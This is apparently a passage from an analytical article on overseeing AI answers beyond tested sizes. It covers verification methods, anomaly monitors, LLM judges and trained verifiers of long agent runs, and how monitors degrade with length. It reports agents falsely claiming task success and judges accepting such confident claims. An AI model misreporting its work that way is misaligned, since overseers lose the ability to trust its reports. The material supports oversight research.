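| Eight paths of 4 nodes | 3 to 11 |
| Four paths of 8 nodes | 5 to 11 |
| Two paths of 16 nodes | 6 to 10 |
| One path of 32 nodes | 7 or more |

The last graph has no upper limit because every pair of its nodes is connected. Any number from 7 to 10 works for all four graphs. Yang, Huang and colleagues prove more generally that a developer can use the training graphs alone to choose a single number of loops that works for every graph up to a certain difficulty. Training with more loops raises that limit but can make training harder. From one starting point, networks with up to four loops trained successfully, while those with six or eight barely improved.

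Errors from running too few loops can be easier to detect than errors from running too many. With too few, the output may connect each node on a path to the next but not the first to the last. A program can detect this contradiction without knowing the answer. But on the two 16-node paths, a network that runs too long eventually connects every pair. That output is consistent, so the same check would accept it.

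### Could a user check the assumptions?

Both October 2026 results, for fixed-precision and looped transformers, depend on assumptions that users can check only in part:

| Result | Assumption | Can a user check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Henry and colleagues | The model rounds every number to a fixed format | Yes, but a 32-bit format has about 4 billion values, which makes the bound enormous |
| | It has no position encodings | Yes, if the design is public, but most language models have them |
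| | A transformer of the same kind, no larger than the model, can do the task perfectly | Only if the user knows the correct rule |
| | For the error-rate guarantee, the model fits all its training data, which are random strings | Only the developer can |
| | For the same guarantee, training works like an idealized learner, such as one that draws random weights until some fit | No, real training works differently |
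| Yang, Huang and colleagues | The network has a simplified form of attention, without softmax | Yes, if the design is public |
| | Training starts from symmetric weights and reaches the best solution for the whole distribution of graphs, not just a sample | The developer can check the start and estimate the rest |
| | Test graphs have the same number of nodes as training graphs | Yes |
| | The number of loops is within the limits for the test graph | Not exactly, without solving the problem |

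The looped result keeps the number of nodes fixed, so it covers longer paths and larger connected parts, not larger graphs. The limits on loops also depend on the size of the largest connected part, and finding that size requires working out which nodes are connected. A user could put worst-case values into the formulas instead, but this would shrink the guaranteed range, possibly to nothing.

The need to know the correct rule similarly limits the guarantee for fixed-precision transformers. People who know the rule well enough to show that a small transformer could follow it can usually write an ordinary program that does the task at any size. If nobody knows the rule, as when a network predicts whether a molecule will be active, nobody can tell whether the guarantee applies.

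## How can people oversee answers to problems larger than any they have checked?

Where no guarantee applies, people can still check a random sample of answers. If the model's error rate is p, the chance that n independent checks all find right answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and 300 checks, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if 300 random checks find no errors, people can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, if n checks find no errors, the error rate is below 3/n with the same confidence.

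Spot checks cover only the kind of problem in the sample. Checking 300 random 20-digit sums gives no evidence about 40-digit sums, and very little about 20-digit sums with long carry chains, which almost never come up at random. Spreading the 300 checks over ten sizes leaves only 30 at each. If all 30 answers at one size are correct, the error rate there could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

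### A ladder of sizes

Large answers usually take more work to check than small ones, so a tester might check a few answers at each problem size before moving to the next. Suppose the tester checks 20 answers each for problems of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 steps, and all 100 are right. The tester can then be 95% confident, for each size separately, that the error rate is below 14%.

The tester can estimate a limit on errors at 320 steps by assuming that every step has the same chance of going wrong at any problem size, and that one wrong step spoils the answer. The tester has checked 20 × 310 = 6,200 steps without an error, so under these assumptions the error rate per step is below about 0.05%, and at most 14% of 320-step answers should be wrong. Without them, the 100 checks set no limit on errors at 320 steps. A model that is perfect up to 200 steps and always wrong after that would have passed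 the same checks.

Such breaks do happen. The parity models of Anil and colleagues were perfect within their trained range and no better than guessing outside it. It is therefore safer to use a model only up to the highest rung it has passed. A few checks on a new rung will reveal a collapse, but they can easily miss a smaller rise in errors:

| Right answers in a row | Error rate could still be | Chance of missing a jump to 50% errors | Chance of missing a jump to 10% errors |
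|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 3% | 59% |
| 20 | 14% | 1 in a million | 12% |
| 100 | 3% | practically zero | 0.003% |

A model can also pass at 160 and 320 steps but fail somewhere in between. The parity models' accuracy sometimes jumped between 0% and nearly 100% from one count of ones to the next. Testers can guard against this by choosing sizes at random across the whole range between two tested sizes. If a model fails completely at more than 14% of the sizes in that range, twenty such checks would probably catch it.

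At some size, nobody can afford even five checks. The methods that remain all need something else:

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Refuse or flag inputs beyond the checked range | A size that people can see in advance |
| Flag whatever looks unfamiliar | Enough successful examples to compare with |
| Check the answer itself | A test that recognizes a right answer |
| Split the problem | Parts of a checked size and a reliable way to join them |
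| Ask a second party to verify the outcome | Someone who can see the outcome and judge it |

### Refusing large inputs

*OmniPilot* (Balamurugan and Bush, 2026) describes a system that flags requests outside the range of its training data. The system helps users of a Harvard computing cluster choose hardware for running a language model by predicting how many tokens per second each option will produce. It stores the range of its training data on seven measures and marks a prediction as low-confidence if the request falls outside the range on any of them.

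The team tried five requests outside the range, with an unfamiliar model, longer texts or more simultaneous users. The predictions were off by 24% to 46%, compared with about 6% inside the range. The system also gives an interval that should contain the true speed 80% of the time, but none of the five intervals did. One ran from 8,669 to 17,815 tokens per second, when the true speed was 24,167. Someone relying on the intervals alone would have had no warning, but the range check flagged all five requests.

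A range check flags every request outside its range, whether the prediction is good or bad. It also covers only the measures its designers chose, so a limit on maze width, for example, won't flag a maze for having loops.

When Balamurugan and Bush calibrated their 80% intervals on a random selection of runs, the intervals covered only 64% to 69% of results for new workloads. Coverage rose to about 80% when they held out whole workloads instead. Someone setting a confidence threshold could similarly hold out the largest problem sizes to see how well the threshold carries over to them.

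### Flagging what looks unfamiliar

If size is hidden, a monitor can measure how unusual a run looks. Naagarajan and Streif recorded a customer-service agent's internal state h just before each action. They compared it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the same measurements in successful runs:

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ)/σ‖ / √d

Here t is the step and d is the number of components in the state. A run's score is its highest zₜ, so a single strange step gives the whole run a high score. The score separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for transcript length. Correcting for length lowered the score's AUROC to 0.679.

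Because the monitor uses the highest value in a run, longer runs produce more false alarms. Suppose each step of a successful run has an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold. The monitor then flags about 10% of successful 10-step runs and 63% of successful 100-step runs. Setting a new threshold for long runs would require a supply of long runs known to be successful. The method already has to be recalibrated for each domain and agent.

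False alarms are also a problem when failures are rare. At a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, a quarter of the alarms are real if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are real if 1% fail. In 1,000 runs with 10 failures, about 6 of the 105 alarms would be real.

People without access to a model's internal state can ask it the same question several times and reject the answer if the responses disagree. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tried this on Apple's on-device language model. On questions with a false premise, such as those about things that don't exist, the share of confident inventions fell from 75% to 3%. In other tests, agreement among five answers had AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.79, while no signal from a single answer exceeded 0.68. These questions did not vary in size, and the method still misses mistakes that recur in every answer.

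A signal that works on familiar problems may also stop working on new ones. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), Campos, Klassert and Ulges trained predictors on one set of programming problems and tested them on another. None reliably predicted whether a model's verdict on a program was right. Predictions of whether the program itself was right held up better on the new set, but largely because the predictors detected which problems were hard. They were much weaker at ranking several programs for the same problem. A signal that only detects large problems would have the same weakness.

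### Checking the answer itself

Some answers are far easier to check than to find, and the gap can grow with the size of the problem. Suppose a model multiplies two square matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, each with 10,000 rows, and returns C. Recomputing C by the usual method takes a trillion multiplications. A method from Rūsiņš Freivalds picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 300 million.

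If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides differ at least half of the time, so twenty rounds with fresh random lists miss an error less than once in a million. This bound holds for every wrong C at every size, so the check is just as reliable for products larger than any checked before. Casting out nines is weaker because it never catches some errors, such as swapped digits.

Machine-checked proofs are the strongest case, because they work for any claim that someone can state formally and prove. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step against the same fixed rules of logic, so a long proof is as trustworthy as a short one. Checking the proof doesn't require understanding how the model found it or measuring the model's confidence.

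People still have to read the statement that the proof establishes. Suppose a model must write a sorting program and prove it works, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, so the statement must also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input. Both requirements fit on a few lines, however long the proof is. But a full description of what an air-traffic system should do could be too long to read reliably.

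Requiring proofs can also leave a user with few answers. On PITA's longer "if ... then" statements, requiring a proof would have blocked every false claim that a statement was true, but also nearly all of the correct claims.

For tasks without a formal statement, a program can sometimes check the result. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways to tell whether agents had completed tasks in computer applications. A program that read the application's state agreed with human judges on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language model that reviewed the agent's steps and screenshots agreed on 95. Because the program examines the final state rather than the steps, its accuracy is less likely to fall on longer tasks. But somebody has to write a test for each task, and the test will miss damage to anything it doesn't check.

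A second party can also check the outcome. In the telecom tests that Advani analyzed, the simulated customer could do this, and false success was rare. This works if the second party can recognize success, which is easy when checking whether a phone has a signal but hard when checking whether a 200-page tax return is right.

### Splitting the problem

If people have checked a model only on small problems, they can try to cut a large one into small parts. Suppose there are k parts and k − 1 joins between them, and the whole answer is right only if all of them are. If each part is wrong with probability ε and each join with probability j, independently, then

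P(whole answer right) = (1 − ε)ᵏ (1 − j)ᵏ⁻¹

After 300 checks without an error, an error rate as high as about 1% per part is still plausible. At that rate, an answer built from 50 parts is wrong 39% of the time, even if the parts are joined perfectly. If each join also fails 1% of the time, that rises to 63%. To keep the whole answer's error rate below 1% with perfect joins, each part's error rate must be below 0.02%, and showing this takes about 15,000 checks without an error. Each check takes little work because the parts are small.

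Combining the answers to smaller problems can go wrong even when every answer is right. Suppose people have checked a model only on two-digit sums and want to use it to add 4758 and 3667. They could split both numbers in half and have the model add the right halves, 58 + 67 = 125, and the left halves, 47 + 36 = 83. They then have to carry the 1 in 125 into the left sum, which gives 8425. If they forget, they get 8325, and checking the two small sums would not reveal the mistake. Similarly, two software functions may each pass their tests but fail together because one returns meters and the other expects feet.

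Some problems don't divide into small independent ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at Tower of Hanoi when asked for only a few moves at a time, because choosing the right moves required a plan for the whole stack.

When one agent splits a problem and delegates the parts to others, the overseer may see only a summary of each part. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) tested seven language models as verifiers on versions of the same agent runs with steps merged, delegated or summarized. It concludes that accuracy on the full record is not enough to show that a verifier is reliable, because reliability also depends on how the evidence is presented.

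### Judges on long agent runs

When no program can check the outcome, developers often ask a language model to read the whole run. Rahman and colleagues tested six frontier models as judges, checking their answers against human labels of each run's first mistake. The best judge found the exact step of that mistake in 26.8% of the faulty software runs and 32.3% of the faulty computer-use runs. If a guess within three steps counts as right, the best scores rise to 48.7% and 54.2%. On the much shorter bioinformatics runs, the best judge found the exact step 63.2% of the time.

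Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges do worse on longer runs, and say this also holds within each domain, but they don't give the figures. Part of the difference between domains arises because a longer run has more steps to choose from. For runs of average length, a random guess would be right about 4% of the time in software and 9% in bioinformatics, so the best judge did roughly seven times better than chance in both.

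Telling whether a run contains any mistake should be easier than finding it. The published precision and recall make it possible to calculate how often two of the judges raised an alarm:

| Domain | Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Mistake-free runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% |
| Software engineering | Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% |
| Computer use | GPT-5.5 | 98% | 80% |
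| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 51% |
| Bioinformatics | GPT-5.5 | 79% | 11% |
| Bioinformatics | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 0% |

In the two domains with long runs, GPT-5.5 flagged most of the runs that had no mistakes, so its alarms aren't a useful sign of failure. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms on software but missed two thirds of the faulty runs.

Rahman and colleagues summarize detection with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of flagged runs that are faulty) and R is recall (the share of faulty runs that are flagged). The best scores were 69.9% on software and 88.2% on computer use, only slightly above the 67.5% and 85.7% or so that flagging every run would score. The best judge clearly beat that rule only on the short bioinformatics runs, with 80.0% against 54.3%.

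### Small trained monitors

The same team trained a verifier called Scout from an open model with only 4 billion parameters. They first trained it on 1,904 runs with a label on every step, and on explanations a larger model had written to match the labels. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct labels.

The reward had to account for about 90% of steps being correct. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i the share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect. A verifier that calls every step correct has R_c = 1 and R_i = 0. The average of the two would give it 0.5, but their product gives it 0. Rahman and colleagues therefore used the product for runs with mistakes, plus a smaller reward for the right overall verdict.

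They report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the frontier judges. It also helps choose among several attempts at a task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer-use tasks, picking the attempt Scout rated highest succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the best single agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the success rate rose only from 76.8% to 78.0%.

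Advani's detectors of false success are even simpler, mainly counting words and word pairs in customer-service transcripts, or sequences of app calls in AppWorld. On tasks that were not in the training data, they reached AUROCs of 0.83 in customer service and 0.95 in AppWorld. The language-model judges, mostly older models, reached at most 0.65 and 0.54. In customer service, the judges tended to mark a run as successful when the agent confidently reported success, and giving them the full task specification didn't help.

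If users flag the most suspicious 10% of customer-service runs, the word-based detector catches 72% of false successes, and half of its flags are false alarms. Advani reports that the best judge catches 13%, but the two figures aren't comparable because the tests contained different shares of false successes. The share was about 7% in the detector's test, while the judge's precision and recall imply about 45% in its test. At 45%, flagging 10% of runs could catch at most 22% of false successes. The detector also has the higher AUROC, which doesn't depend on this share, so it is still better, but by less than 72% and 13% suggest.

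### Do the monitors have a size problem too?

Neither Scout nor Advani's detectors were tested on runs longer than those they were trained on. Scout's main test runs came from the same two benchmarks as its training runs, and its test on an unfamiliar domain used the bioinformatics runs, which are much shorter.

Advani split training and test data by task, model and domain, but never by length. A detector trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or vice versa, had an AUROC of only 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83, but people lack such labels for problems too large to check.

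*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven language models as safety monitors on artificial agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. In the condition where the monitors had the most help, their average accuracy declined smoothly with length, but no individual monitor followed that pattern. Two monitors that were near-perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, found that six monitors separated good plans from bad ones best when they reviewed only one or two actions at a time.

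Testers therefore also need to evaluate monitors at a series of increasing problem sizes, measuring at each size how often the monitor misses wrong answers and how often it flags right ones. If natural failures are scarce at large sizes, testers can insert known errors into long, correct runs. This may overstate how well the monitor catches errors, since an inserted error can be easier to notice than one that an agent made for plausible reasons.

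### Will better verifiers keep pace?

The optimistic case is that some agent has already succeeded at nearly every task in Terminal-Bench V2, and what is missing is a way to recognize the successful run. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a perfect verifier choosing among all the runs on the benchmark's leaderboard would find a successful one for 98.9% of the tasks. Existing judges have obvious room to improve, since ordinary scoring by a language model ends in a tie 27% of the time. Scout's results suggest that good labels can matter more than a large model. Where a program can test outcomes, developers can label runs of longer and longer tasks without asking people to read them.

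However, choosing the best of several attempts is easier than knowing whether any of them is right. On a problem far beyond the checked range, every attempt may be wrong, and a verifier that only ranks them will still put one first. Labels are also available only for tasks that programs can check. A verifier trained on those tasks may or may not work on others, and the results of Campos and colleagues are not encouraging.

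Oversight can also become harder as agents improve. When failures become rarer, a larger share of the alarms from a monitor of the same quality are false, as in the fall from 25% to 6% above. If developers use a verifier to train or select agents, the remaining errors will tend to be ones the verifier misses. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

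Overseeing answers to larger problems seems most feasible when the task has a proof checker, an exact test or a quick random check like the one for matrices, because these methods follow the same rules at every size and don't have to extrapolate. Oversight is more doubtful when the only verifier is another trained model. That verifier has also been checked only on a limited range of sizes, and nothing in these studies suggests that its range extends further than that of the model it oversees.
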